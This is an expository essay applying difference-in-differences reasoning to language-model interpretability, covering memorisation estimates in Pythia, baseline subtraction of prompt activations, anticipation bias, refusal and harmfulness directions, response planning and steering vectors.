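The term $\alpha_i$ covers everything fixed about the unit, $\phi_t$ covers whatever shifts all units equally in period $t$, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ covers the rest. Subtracting the first period from the second cancels $\alpha_i$, and subtracting one group's change from the other's then cancels $\phi_t$. But if $\varepsilon_{it}$ changes more on average in one group than in the other, that difference remains in the estimate.

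Roth and colleagues give the example of Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, which Democratic-leaning states were more likely to expand. If the economy grew faster in those states over the same years, more of their residents would have got insurance through a job, and the estimated effect of the expansion would wrongly include this increase. A larger sample would not remove this bias. They also note that the usual standard errors assume many independent groups of units, and a study of two states has only two, however many restaurants it surveys.

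### Levels or logarithms?

Parallel trends can also hold on one scale and fail on another. Suppose average pay doubles in both groups, from 10 to 20 in the comparison group and from 30 to 60 in the treated group. In levels, the treated group gained 30 and the comparison group gained 10, so the estimated effect is 20. In logarithms, which turn equal percentage changes into equal differences, both groups changed by the same amount, so the estimated effect is zero. If the treated group had reached only 40, the estimated effect would be zero in levels and a loss of one third in logarithms. We can't determine from the data which scale is right, because that depends on whether pay in the two groups would have grown by the same amount or the same percentage without the treatment.

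*When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (Roth and Sant'Anna, 2020) shows that for parallel trends to hold on every scale that preserves the order of outcomes, the whole distribution of untreated outcomes has to shift in parallel, not just its mean. This happens essentially only when treatment is as good as randomly assigned, when each group's distribution of untreated outcomes stays constant over time, or when the population is a mixture of people who meet the first condition and people who meet the second.

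Their example of a mixture is a workforce that is half young and half old. Young workers' earnings change over time but have the same distribution in both groups. Old workers' earnings differ between the groups but stay constant over time. Average earnings rise by 10.47 in both groups, from 22.65 to 33.12 in the comparison group and from 51.10 to 61.57 in the treated group. Average log earnings also rise by the same amount in both groups, 0.50, from 2.50 to 3.00 in the comparison group and from 3.00 to 3.50 in the treated group.

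Researchers can check consequences of the condition on the whole distribution. Roth and Sant'Anna studied American states that raised their minimum wage between 2007 and 2015, and used the change in the other states to infer how many people would have earned each wage without the increases. The inferred number was negative for wages of about $5 to $7 an hour, which is impossible, and chance could not plausibly explain it (p < 0.001). Parallel trends could still hold on some particular scale, but a researcher would have to justify choosing that scale. When the comparison started in 2010 instead, the test found no clear violation (p = 0.29), but this doesn't show that the choice of scale is irrelevant.

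### Memorisation during training

*Difference-in-Differences Designs*, a guide for practitioners by Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), describes the theory of the two-group, two-period case as well understood but warns that practice can be ad hoc in more complex designs. When units receive the treatment at different times, a common complication, the standard regression uses some already-treated units as a comparison group for others. If the effect on those earlier units is still growing, the regression subtracts that growth from the estimate. Roth and colleagues point out that in extreme cases the estimate can be negative even when the treatment benefits every unit. Newer estimators avoid this by using only units that have not yet received the treatment as the comparison group.

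Training a language model has this staggered structure because the model trains on different batches of text at different steps. In *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, Pietro Lesci and colleagues use this structure to measure memorisation, which they define as how much training on a text changes the model's ability to predict it. The treatment is a training step that includes the text, and the outcome is the text's log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the whole text. The comparison group is validation text, which the model never trains on. The periods are checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training.

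If the model trains on a batch at step $g$, its memorisation of that batch at checkpoint $c$ is

$$\hat\tau_{g,c} = \big(\bar Y_c(g) - \bar Y_{g-1}(g)\big) - \big(\bar Y_c(\infty) - \bar Y_{g-1}(\infty)\big)$$

where $\bar Y_c(g)$ is the average log-likelihood of the batch at checkpoint $c$ and $\infty$ marks the validation text. For example, suppose the log-likelihood of a batch rises by 100 after the model trains on it, while that of the validation text rises by 70 over the same steps. The 70 reflects the model's general improvement at predicting English, and the remaining 30 is memorisation.

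A popular alternative has no comparison group and counts a text as memorised if the model can complete it word for word from its opening. This assumes that the model could not have done so without training on the text. The assumption is reasonable for long, intricate passages, but a model might complete a short or formulaic one without having seen it.

Comparing trained and validation text at a single checkpoint would also be simpler, and it would be valid if both were random samples from the same source. But developers may remove duplicates only from the training text, which would make one set easier to predict than the other. Difference-in-differences is still valid if that gap stays constant across checkpoints. It requires only parallel trends (without training on a batch, the model's performance on it would have changed by the same amount as on validation text) and no anticipation (training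 on a batch has no effect before it happens).

Both assumptions are more credible here than in most economic studies. A random shuffle determines when the model sees each text, so nothing corresponds to people enrolling in a programme after a bad year. Anticipation could arise if an earlier batch contained a copy of the same text, and Lesci and colleagues reduced that risk by using models trained on deduplicated data. The assumption of no interference is harder to defend, because training on one text can improve predictions of similar ones. If it improves predictions of the validation text, the subtraction removes that shared improvement, and the estimate includes only the additional improvement on the trained text.

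They studied the Pythia models, eight transformers with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order. Checkpoints were available only every 1,000 steps, so they treated all the batches between two checkpoints as one group. They evaluated about 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 validation sequences, each roughly 2,000 tokens long, at 96 checkpoints covering the first pass through the data.

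Larger models memorised more and for longer, and the smallest showed no lasting memorisation. Memorisation immediately after a batch was strongest early in training and followed the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. But by the end of the first pass, the models had forgotten many batches and retained the most recent ones best. Lesci and colleagues suggest that large early updates overwrite what the model has just learned, whereas small late updates leave it in place, but they did not test this by changing the learning-rate schedule. The pattern was similar across sizes, so memorisation in the 12-billion-parameter model could be predicted from the 410-million-parameter one.

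The periods are training steps, so the two measurements of a text use the same words but different versions of the model. A within-prompt difference instead compares different words in a single version. Parallel trends are believable for Pythia because its training data was randomly shuffled. A model does not refuse prompts at random, so a within-prompt difference lacks this justification.

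## When does subtracting the encoding baseline remove a confound?

Subtracting the encoding baseline removes a confound completely only if the confound adds the same amount to the activations during the prompt and the response. If its contribution shrinks in the response, the subtraction takes away too much, and if it grows, some of it remains. For a single confound, subtracting leaves a smaller error than not subtracting only if the confound keeps more than half of its strength from prompt to response.

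### Four parts of an activation

Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, separate the effect of a token's position from the effect of the text it belongs to. For text $i$ at position $t$, they write the activation as

$$h_{i,t} = \mu + \mathrm{pos}_t + \mathrm{ctx}_i + \mathrm{resid}_{i,t}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over all texts and positions, $\mathrm{pos}_t$ is the average deviation from $\mu$ at position $t$, and $\mathrm{ctx}_i$ is the average deviation in text $i$. The residual is the part that depends on the particular combination of text and position. In the models they examined, which included GPT-2 and Llama 2, the $\mathrm{ctx}$ vectors clustered by document and topic. This is encouraging because a baseline should remove topic, but they also call the residual "not negligible".

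A within-prompt difference needs two changes to this scheme. The phases replace the positions, and the behaviour gets a term of its own. (Song and Zhong did not test this version.) Take one layer and one direction, and let $e_i$ and $g_i$ now stand for prompt $i$'s average projections onto that direction, so that both are single numbers. Then

$$e_i = c_i \qquad\qquad g_i = c_i + s + x_i + b_i$$

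- $c_i$ is the **prompt content**, everything about the prompt that shows up along this direction while the model reads it.
- $s$ is the **common phase shift**, which is the same for every prompt.
- $x_i$ is the **content-by-phase interaction**, the amount by which the content's contribution changes between the phases.
- $b_i$ is the **behaviour component**, which is zero for comparison prompts.

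The first equation assumes that the behaviour has not yet begun during the encoding phase. Subtracting it from the second gives the within-prompt difference, and subtracting the comparison group's average then gives the difference-in-differences:

$$w_i = s + x_i + b_i$$

$$\bar w_B - \bar w_C = \bar b_B + (\bar x_B - \bar x_C)$$

The within-prompt difference removes only $c_i$. The difference-in-differences also removes $s$. The interaction remains after both subtractions unless its average is the same in the two groups.

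Educational research has a similar problem with tests given before and after a course. *Conditioning on the pre-test versus gain score modeling* (2021) describes how a student's ability cancels out of the gain score, the post-test score minus the pre-test score. By the same algebra, it cancels only if it affects both scores equally. If it affects the post-test score more, abler students will gain more even from a useless course.

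Position is one source of the common shift, since response tokens always come after prompt tokens. On a scale from 0 to 1, Song and Zhong put the relative size of the positional part at 0.76–0.84 in GPT-2 but 0.07–0.21 in Llama 2. A within-prompt difference without a comparison group includes all of this shift. A comparison group removes it if the two groups have similar prompt lengths and similar response lengths.

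### A worked example

Suppose these are the average projections onto a refusal direction:

| | Encoding | Generation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour prompts | 3.0 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| Comparison prompts | 1.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Difference | 2.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 |

The between-prompt difference in the generation phase is 3.5, the within-prompt difference is 4.0 and the difference-in-differences is 1.5. To tell which is closest to the truth, we need to know what would have happened to the behaviour prompts without the behaviour.

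Let the carry-over $\rho$ be the fraction of the content signal that persists into the generation phase. Without the behaviour, a prompt that starts at $c_i$ would then reach $s + \rho c_i$, so the interaction is $x_i = (\rho - 1)c_i$. Suppose $\rho = 0.5$ and $s = 3$. The comparison prompts start at 1.0 and reach $3 + 0.5 \times 1.0 = 3.5$, which matches the observed value. The behaviour prompts start at 3.0, so without the behaviour they would have reached $3 + 0.5 \times 3.0 = 4.5$. They reached 7.0, so the behaviour component is 2.5.

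All three estimates are wrong. The between-prompt difference is too high by 1 because half of the original gap of 2 remains in the response and the method counts it as behaviour. The difference-in-differences is too low by 1 because it subtracts the whole gap when only half of it remained. The within-prompt difference is too high by 1.5 because it includes the common shift of 3, and the loss of half the content offsets 1.5 of that.

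But the same four averages are compatible with other values of the carry-over:

| Carry-over | Common shift | True behaviour component | Error of the between-prompt difference | Error of the difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | −2 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | +2 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | +3 | +1 |

At a carry-over of 1.75, the behaviour component would be zero. We cannot tell from the data which row is right, because there are five unknowns (two content levels, the shift, the carry-over and the behaviour component) and only four averages. Each method therefore assumes a value for the carry-over, $\rho = 0$ for the between-prompt difference and $\rho = 1$ for the difference-in-differences, and is correct if that value holds.

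### The one-half rule

Write $G = \bar e_B - \bar e_C$ for the content gap, the difference between the groups in the encoding phase. Under the same assumptions,

$$
\begin{aligned}
\bar g_B - \bar g_C &= (s + \rho\,\bar c_B + \bar b_B) - (s + \rho\,\bar c_C) = \bar b_B + \rho\,G \\
\bar w_B - \bar w_C &= \bar b_B + \rho\,G - G = \bar b_B + (\rho - 1)\,G
\end{aligned}
$$

The between-prompt difference has a bias of $\rho G$, and the difference-in-differences has a bias of $(\rho - 1)G$. The second is smaller in magnitude when $|\rho - 1| < |\rho|$, or equivalently when $\rho > 1/2$. Subtraction therefore helps even when the content signal grows. At a carry-over of 1.5, for example, the bias is $0.5G$ with subtraction and $1.5G$ without it. If the signal flips sign, so that $\rho$ is negative, subtraction increases the magnitude of the bias.

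The same result appears in Ham and Miratrix (2022), *Benefits and costs of matching prior to a Difference in Differences analysis*, which re-examines a study of whether a change of principal lowers students' mathematics scores. In their linear model, a hidden trait of the school affects scores with strength $\beta_0$ before the change and $\beta_1$ after it, and the two groups of schools differ in this trait by $\delta$. Comparing the groups only after the change gives a bias of $\beta_1\delta$, while difference-in-differences gives a bias of $(\beta_1 - \beta_0)\delta$. Setting $\beta_0 = 1$ and $\beta_1 = \rho$ gives the two formulas above.

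The rule becomes less tidy when the groups also differ in something that arises only during the response. In the bias formula of Ghanem and colleagues, the term $S$ covers such differences, and it adds equally to both errors. For a positive gap, subtraction then wins when

$$\rho > \frac{1}{2} - \frac{S}{G}$$

With a gap of 2 and $S = -0.5$, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

A correlation between the prompt and response phases does not measure the carry-over, because it ignores scale. If every reading fell to a tenth of its original size, the correlation would be 1 and the carry-over would be 0.1. Choi, Cho and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.69 between expert use in the prompt and in the response, but we cannot infer from this that the carry-over is above one half.

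The size of the gap can matter more than the carry-over. With a gap of 0.2 and a carry-over of zero, the difference-in-differences estimate has an error of only 0.2, whereas with a gap of 10 and a carry-over of 0.9 the error is 1. Choosing comparison prompts that resemble the behaviour prompts may therefore matter more than the choice of estimator.

### One direction or the whole vector

Everything so far concerns a single direction. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) states the condition that an ordinary between-prompt difference needs: the other components of the activation must have similar means in the two groups. Difference-in-differences replaces this with a condition on changes. Let $d$ be the average change that the behaviour prompts would have shown without the behaviour, minus the average change in the comparison prompts. This is a vector with as many entries as the activation. Parallel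 trends then requires

$$u \cdot d = 0 \quad \text{for one direction } u \qquad\qquad d = 0 \quad \text{for the whole vector}$$

The parallel trends assumption is equivalent to assuming that, without the treatment, the gap between the groups would be the same in both periods. Marx, Tamer and Tang (2022) give this form in *Parallel Trends and Dynamic Choices*, and it is often easier to judge.

The condition for one direction is much weaker, and it can hold by chance. *Bias-Variance Tradeoff of Matching Prior to Difference-in-Differences When Parallel Trends is Violated* (2025) shows that with several confounds, only the sum of their contributions has to be zero. Suppose topic has a gap of 2 and a carry-over of 0.5, so it contributes −1, and prompt length has a gap of 1 and a carry-over of 2, so it contributes +1. These errors cancel along this direction, but may not along another direction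 or with a different set of prompts.

The weaker condition is enough if the direction came from separate data. But if the researcher uses the difference-in-differences vector itself as the direction, the stronger condition is needed, because any nonzero $d$ becomes part of that vector and can tilt it away from the behaviour.

Content can also move from one direction to another, which the single number $\rho$ cannot describe. Suppose the groups differ by 2 along direction 1 in the encoding phase, and the same content appears along direction 2 in the generation phase:

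| | Gap in encoding | Gap in generation without the behaviour | Error of the difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction 1 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Direction 2 | 0 | 2 | +2 |

The groups have equal baselines along direction 2, yet the method counts 2 units of content as behaviour. Equal baselines along the direction of interest therefore don't guarantee that subtraction removes the confound.

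The one-half rule has a version for vectors. Let $\Delta$ be the gap in the encoding phase and $v$ the gap that would exist in the generation phase without the behaviour. The between-prompt difference has the error $v$, and the difference-in-differences has the error $v - \Delta$. Since

$$|v - \Delta|^2 = |v|^2 - 2\,v\cdot\Delta + |\Delta|^2$$

subtraction gives the shorter error vector only when $v \cdot \Delta > |\Delta|^2 / 2$. More than half of the original gap must survive along its original direction. In the table above none of it does, so subtraction lengthens the error from 2 to about 2.8.

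### Interactions can be the computation itself

With two groups and two phases, the difference-in-differences is by definition the interaction between group and phase. It adds the behaviour component to the leftover content interaction, and no arithmetic on the four averages can separate them. It would help to know how large interactions in transformers usually are.

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, measured this in small transformers that they trained on artificial sequences. A hidden rule generated each sequence, and the model had to infer the rule from the symbols so far. They then asked how much of the variation in activations came from the rule, from the current symbol and from the interaction of the two. These are the interaction's shares of the variation that rule and symbol together explain:

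| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice rolls | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Markov chains | <0.1% | 0.4% | 1.9% | 12.5% | 42.0% | 51.2% |

The difference between the rows makes sense because the next roll of a biased die depends only on which die it is, so the model doesn't need to combine the die with the last roll. In a Markov chain, the probabilities for the next symbol depend on the rule and the current symbol together, and the late layers have to combine them. If large language models are similar, subtraction should be safer in early layers than in late ones. But this experiment used six-layer models and measured interactions between a rule and a symbol, not between prompt content and phase.

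In a pretrained model, interactions between inputs can carry the answer. In *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts such as one that describes a conference "between January 13 and March 13" and says this is the same length of time as between May 13 and a date the model has to supply. The correct month in this example is July. The model's top three predictions included the correct month in 85.4% of prompts. They varied the three months independently and split the last token's activation into an overall mean, a separate effect for each month, an interaction for each pair of months and an interaction of all three.

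This split works like a larger difference-in-differences. It takes the average activation for January–April minus that for January–March, then subtracts the same difference with February in place of January. The separate effects of the months cancel, leaving only the interaction between the first two months.

When Arora and colleagues removed that interaction, accuracy fell most around layers 15–17. In the layers after that, removing the three-way interaction did the most damage. From then on, keeping only the overall mean and the three-way interaction gave better accuracy than the unmodified model, so discarding interactions as a nuisance would have removed the calculation.

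The interactions for the other two pairs of months were also clearly organised by the number of months between the two months. Removing these interactions barely changed accuracy. So a component can remain after a double subtraction and look orderly even though the model does not use it to produce the answer.

### Two responses to the same prompt

Sampling can lead a model to refuse a prompt on one occasion and answer it on another. With such a pair, the encoding baseline makes no difference at all. Let $g_i^{(1)}$ and $g_i^{(2)}$ be the average activation vectors of the two responses. Both have the same baseline $e_i$, because of causal masking. For any direction $u$,

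$$u\cdot\big(g_i^{(1)} - e_i\big) - u\cdot\big(g_i^{(2)} - e_i\big) = u\cdot g_i^{(1)} - u\cdot g_i^{(2)}$$

The proof requires only that $e_i$ be the same on both sides, so a more sophisticated baseline, such as a fitted prediction of the response's activations from the prompt, would also cancel.

Subtracting the encoding baseline does not change how a probe with a fixed direction ranks responses to the same question, because those responses share a baseline. If the probe ranks correct and incorrect responses to the same question no better than chance before subtraction, it will do no better afterwards. Its score on responses pooled across questions may change, because different prompts have different baselines. Training a new probe on the subtracted activations can also help or hurt, because the new probe may learn a different direction.

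The proof fails for cosine similarity, which divides the projection by the length of the activation. For example, let $u$ point along the first axis, let the baseline be $(0, 4)$, and let the two responses have activations $(3, 4)$ and $(4, 3)$:

| | Projection before subtraction | Projection after | Cosine before | Cosine after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Response 2 | 4 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

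The projections differ by 1 with or without the baseline. The cosines change order, because subtraction shortens the two vectors by different amounts.

Computing the cosines first and then subtracting them restores the cancellation for two responses to one prompt, but content that stays constant between the encoding and generation phases no longer cancels. Suppose $u$ is the first coordinate axis and an activation goes from $(3, 4)$ in the encoding phase to $(3, 9)$ in the generation phase. Its projection onto $u$ is 3 in both phases, yet its cosine with $u$ drops from 0.60 to 0.32 because the vector grew in an unrelated direction. Roth and Sant'Anna showed that parallel trends holds under every order-preserving change of scale only under strict conditions, and cosine similarity does not even preserve the order of the projections.

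Scaling the direction to length one, as Dadfar did, is harmless because it multiplies every projection by the same number. Normalisation does not always cause problems in practice either. Transformers rescale their activations inside each layer, and *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) found that this rescaling left a similar decomposition intact. It is still safest to subtract and project first, then standardise the resulting numbers with one constant for all prompts.

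### Activations help to cause the behaviour

In economics, the treatment changes the outcome. New Jersey's minimum wage law could affect a restaurant's employment, but no single restaurant's employment determined the law. In a transformer, the outcome is an activation and the "treatment" is a behaviour such as refusal, which the model computes from its activations, so the outcome in effect determines the treatment.

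Marx and colleagues give a simple case in which subtracting the baseline can fail to remove a confound. Suppose everyone who is unemployed in the first period enrols in a training programme, and nobody else does. Without the programme, employment among those who enrol could only rise or stay the same, and employment among the others could only fall or stay the same. The two changes can be equal, as the subtraction requires, only if nobody's employment would have changed. The same problem arises if a model refuses whenever some reading in the prompt passes a threshold and high readings tend to fall back afterwards.

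Whether a model shows the behaviour can also depend on activations during the response, which are part of the second measurement. For this case, Ghanem and colleagues require every unit's untreated outcome to change by exactly the same amount, which they note can be checked in the comparison group. Here, every comparison prompt would need to have the same within-prompt difference, which is implausible if the prompts differ at all.

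Suppose four prompts all have a baseline reading of 2. Early in the response, before the wording shows whether the model will refuse, the readings are 3, 4, 6 and 7, and the model goes on to refuse whenever the reading is above 5. The readings rose by an average of 4.5 for the refused prompts and 1.5 for the answered ones, so the difference-in-differences is 3, even though refusing had no effect on these earlier readings.

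An economist would call the whole 3 selection bias. For someone looking for the computation behind refusal, the 3 may be exactly the right signal, because in this example the reading decides whether the model refuses. But the arithmetic would be the same if the reading only rose with the topic of the prompt and some other part of the model made the decision.

Once the response is under way, the text already written also affects the activations. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) notes that the first token often indicates where a response is heading, as when "Unfortunately" precedes a non-answer. Every later token can attend to that word. An average over a long refusal therefore mixes activations that led the model to refuse with activations that reflect the refusal already written, and the second kind may well dominate.

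The behaviour component is hard to define without specifying how the behaviour would have been prevented. To prevent a refusal, for example, a researcher could draw another sample, supply a forced response or alter an activation inside the model. Each method leaves the model in a different state, so what the activations would have been without the refusal depends on the method.

The estimate always describes how much more the reading rose on behaviour prompts than on comparison prompts. It also has a straightforward causal meaning if the experimenter randomly assigns something, such as an instruction to refuse. Even then, it measures the instruction's effect on the change in activations, and the baseline may already contain some of the instruction's effect because the instruction is part of the prompt.

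## Is the behaviour already present before generation begins?

Many behaviours are partly present before generation begins. When a model is about to refuse a request or follow a style instruction, the activations at the last few prompt tokens already reflect that behaviour, so subtracting them removes some of it along with the confounds. Results that a model works out step by step, such as the answer to a chain of sums, mostly appear during the response, so subtracting the prompt activations removes less of them.

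### How anticipation shrinks the estimate

If New Jersey's restaurants had cut jobs before the first survey, the estimate would have been wrong by the number of jobs cut. The same error arises when a behaviour begins in the prompt. Let $k$ be the share of the behaviour component $b_i$ that is already in the baseline. Then

$$e_i = c_i + k\,b_i \qquad\qquad g_i = c_i + s + x_i + b_i$$

$$w_i = g_i - e_i = s + x_i + (1-k)\,b_i$$

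Subtracting a comparison group does not help, because its behaviour component is zero in both phases. The difference-in-differences still contains only $(1-k)\,\bar b_B$.

Suppose the reading for the comparison prompts rises from 1 in the encoding phase to 4 in the generation phase. Suppose also that the behaviour prompts would give the same readings without the behaviour, and that the behaviour adds 5 to their response.

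| Share $k$ already in the baseline | Behaviour prompts, encoding | Behaviour prompts, generation | Change | Difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| 1 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 7 | 9 | 2 | −1 |

At $k = 1$, the subtraction removes the behaviour's signal completely. If the signal is stronger in the prompt than in the response, the estimate has the wrong sign.

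This error is hard to notice. At $k = 0.4$, the two groups already differ by 2 in the encoding phase, and the averages are the same whether that gap comes from the topic of the prompts or is an early form of the refusal. We should subtract the gap only if it comes from the topic.

As with the boundary token, the length of the prompt matters. If a refusal signal is at full strength in the last five prompt tokens and absent before them, $k$ is 0.05 for the average over a 100-token prompt and 0.5 for a ten-token prompt.

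### Predicting the response from the prompt

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, tested how much of a response one can predict from activations recorded before the first response token. They trained small neural networks as probes on four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and on their base versions. The probes had to predict six properties of the coming response:

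- its length in tokens
- the number of steps in a mathematical solution
- which animal would appear in a story
- which option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning
- whether its answer to a hard multiple-choice question would be correct (which they call "answer confidence")
- whether it would judge a factual claim correctly

The predictions of length and number of steps correlated strongly with the true values for the instruction-tuned models and less strongly for the base models. The other four properties were predictable above chance in both kinds of model. Asking the models themselves worked much worse. The base models' estimates of their response length had almost no correlation with the actual length, and most instruction-tuned models did only slightly better.

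Several controls rule out simple explanations for the probes' success. Dong and colleagues excluded stories with an animal in the first two words and answers that opened with the chosen option, so the probes could not succeed by reading the first token. They also balanced the classes, so always guessing the same class would not help. Probes trained on one dataset also worked on another for the same task, though less well.

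But the comparison was with random guessing, and much of this may be predictable from the prompt's text. A question about why oceans matter tends to get a longer answer than a question about a date, so a probe that detected the kind of question could predict the length even if the model had no plan. Transfer between datasets doesn't rule this out, because the same kinds of question occur in both. Dong and colleagues also always took the model's most probable token, so the response was a fixed function of the prompt. The prompt's activations must therefore contain enough information to predict the response in principle, and the experiment shows only that a small probe can extract some of it.

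A successful probe may be detecting $c_i$ in the equations above, which we want to subtract, or $k\,b_i$, which we want to keep. Dong and colleagues did not intervene on the activations and left to later work whether the model uses this information.

### Why prompt tokens carry information for later

Training scores each position on how well it predicts the next token, so it isn't obvious why a model would compute anything there for tokens further ahead. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations. In **pre-caching**, the model computes something at position 10 that is useless for predicting token 11 but helps with token 21. This can happen because later positions attend to position 10, so training also adjusts the computation there to reduce their errors. In **breadcrumbs**, the computation most useful for predicting token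 11 happens to help with token 21 as well.

To separate the two, they trained "myopic" models, in which errors at later positions could not influence the computation at earlier ones. On an artificial task that rewards preparing sine values in advance, an ordinary model had an error of 0.003 and a myopic model had an error of 1.03. Always answering zero gives an error of 1.26. So transformers learn to pre-cache when a task requires it.

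On ordinary text the difference was small. A myopic version of GPT-2 had a loss of 3.40, compared with 3.28 for the ordinary version and 5.33 for a version that could not use earlier tokens. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of context without pre-caching. Pre-caching mattered more in the larger Pythia models, which had up to 2.8 billion parameters.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) adds a third mechanism, called circuit sharing. The same weights operate at every position, so a feature learned because it is useful at some positions will also appear at others where it is useless. One of the paper's tasks had a first half of random tokens and a second half that repeated the most frequent token so far. Knowing the most frequent token doesn't help predict the random half, but probes could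 still recover it there. The token was hardest to recover in models trained without pre-caching or circuit sharing.

They found the same pattern in a transformer trained to predict legal moves in Othello. For squares that did not affect the next legal move, both circuit sharing and pre-caching contributed to the model's representation of the square, and the estimate for circuit sharing was larger (95% interval 2.9 to 9.9, against 0.6 to 3.1 for pre-caching).

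Circuit sharing complicates the use of an encoding baseline. A component that the model uses to write a refusal could also activate while the model processes a prompt that resembles a refusal, even if the model is not yet preparing its response. Subtracting the baseline would still remove that component.

How far ahead the information extends depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information the computation before the next token contains about later tokens. For sequences generated by a formal grammar, this information decreased steadily with distance. It stayed comparatively high when the model had to find a path through a graph, which makes sense because a wrong first step can make the goal unreachable.

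### Harmfulness comes before refusal

Refusal has the best evidence about where in the prompt a behaviour appears. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the last token of the user's instruction with the boundary token, which is the last of the template tokens that follow the instruction.

Harmful instructions are usually refused and harmless ones usually accepted, so ordinary examples cannot separate harmfulness from refusal. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the exceptions, and checked whether their activations were closer to those of refused harmful instructions or accepted harmless ones:

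| Instruction | At the end of the instruction | At the end of the template |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Closer to refused harmful | Closer to accepted harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Closer to accepted harmless | Closer to refused harmful |

The activations group by harmfulness at the end of the instruction, and a few tokens later they group by how the model will respond. These are tendencies in averages, so some refusal signal could well exist earlier without dominating the grouping.

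The directions built from the two positions had different effects. Zhao and colleagues added a question to harmless instructions that told the model to reply "Certainly" if the instruction could cause harm and "No" otherwise. Pushing activations along the harmfulness direction changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1.

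In an online discussion of the paper, the researchers say that the refusal direction may be rather shallow and directly elicit words such as "No" or "Sorry". The signal at the end of the template could therefore partly reflect the first word of the reply, which is the boundary-token problem again.

For a study of refusal, the obvious remedy is to end the baseline with the user's instruction and leave out the template. The baseline would still contain the harmfulness signal, but because the harmfulness and refusal directions have a similarity of only 0.1, a harmfulness signal of size 3 would add just 0.3 to a reading along the refusal direction. However, if the harmfulness signal weakened in the response, the full difference vector would include a component pointing away from harmfulness, and someone who used the vector for steering might add that component without noticing. This baseline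 is also wrong for studying the judgement of harm itself, because it already contains that judgement.

### Answers that appear only during the reasoning

Arithmetic gives a different result. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) had models write out their reasoning (chain of thought, or CoT) before answering problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". They trained a separate linear probe for each combination of token position, layer and variable, and no equation appeared in both the training and test problems.

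For problems of this form, the best probe on Qwen2.5-7B recovered the value of A in 17.9% of cases before the reasoning began and in at least 97% once it was under way. For B, which takes only one addition, the figures were 50.5% and 100%. Across nine models, accuracy for A before the reasoning ranged from 17.8% to 26.0%. A value stated outright in the problem, such as "B = 2", was fully readable from the start, so the probes could find a number when it was present.

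Kudo and colleagues then replaced activations with those from a different problem. Replacing them in the written reasoning often changed the final answer to the other problem's answer, while replacing them in the problem statement had little effect. This comparison is biased towards finding an effect of the reasoning, because they kept the written steps fixed and those steps contain the intermediate results. But in Qwen2.5-7B, replacing activations in the problem statement also had almost no effect on the first intermediate result, "B = 5". That result did change when they replaced activations at the equation "B = 2 + 3", which the model had just copied from the problem. In some other model families, the problem statement had a weak influence.

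This seems to contradict Dong and colleagues, who could predict from the prompt which option a model would choose after explaining itself. The results probably differ because their questions needed common sense or social knowledge, and a model can often retrieve such answers without working anything out. Kudo and colleagues make a similar point about an experiment by Kyle Cox, in which a probe at the end of the prompt predicted a model's answers to questions about sports but did poorly on logical deduction.

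More capable models may also do more of the computation before they start generating. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the accuracy for B before the reasoning was 50.5% at 7 and 14 billion parameters and 67.4% at 32 billion. Dong and colleagues likewise found that responses were more predictable from the prompt in larger models of the same family. A baseline that is valid for one model might therefore not be valid for a stronger one.

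### The prompt can steer better than the answer

Being able to predict a behaviour from an activation doesn't show that the activation helps to produce it. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, tested this by building steering vectors from different parts of a text. The behaviours included mentioning a given thing, writing in a certain style, refusing and talking nonsense. The prompts contained an explicit instruction, such as to use many emojis, and the answers followed it. These are the average success rates over three models:

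| Source text | Last token | Average over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Prompt and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

The boundary token was the best single source, and averages over answers that visibly contained the behaviour were the worst. Each score is the best across many layers and steering strengths, so the absolute values are too optimistic. However, the boundary token still scored higher than the answer average when Ye and colleagues chose these settings on separate questions.

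The answer-only text also lacks the instruction, so this comparison changes two things at once. Tasks such as giving the antonym of "big" are more informative, because the mapping is finished once the model has written "small". In these tasks, activations from just before the answer steered far better than averages over text that included the answer, even when the prompt contained examples but no instruction.

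Ye and colleagues also removed the part along the boundary direction from the vectors built from prompt and answer together. Success fell from 0.521 to 0.305 in Gemma 2, from 0.231 to 0.149 in Llama 3.1 and from 0.527 to 0.334 in Qwen2.5. Much of these vectors' effect therefore comes from a direction that is also present before the answer.

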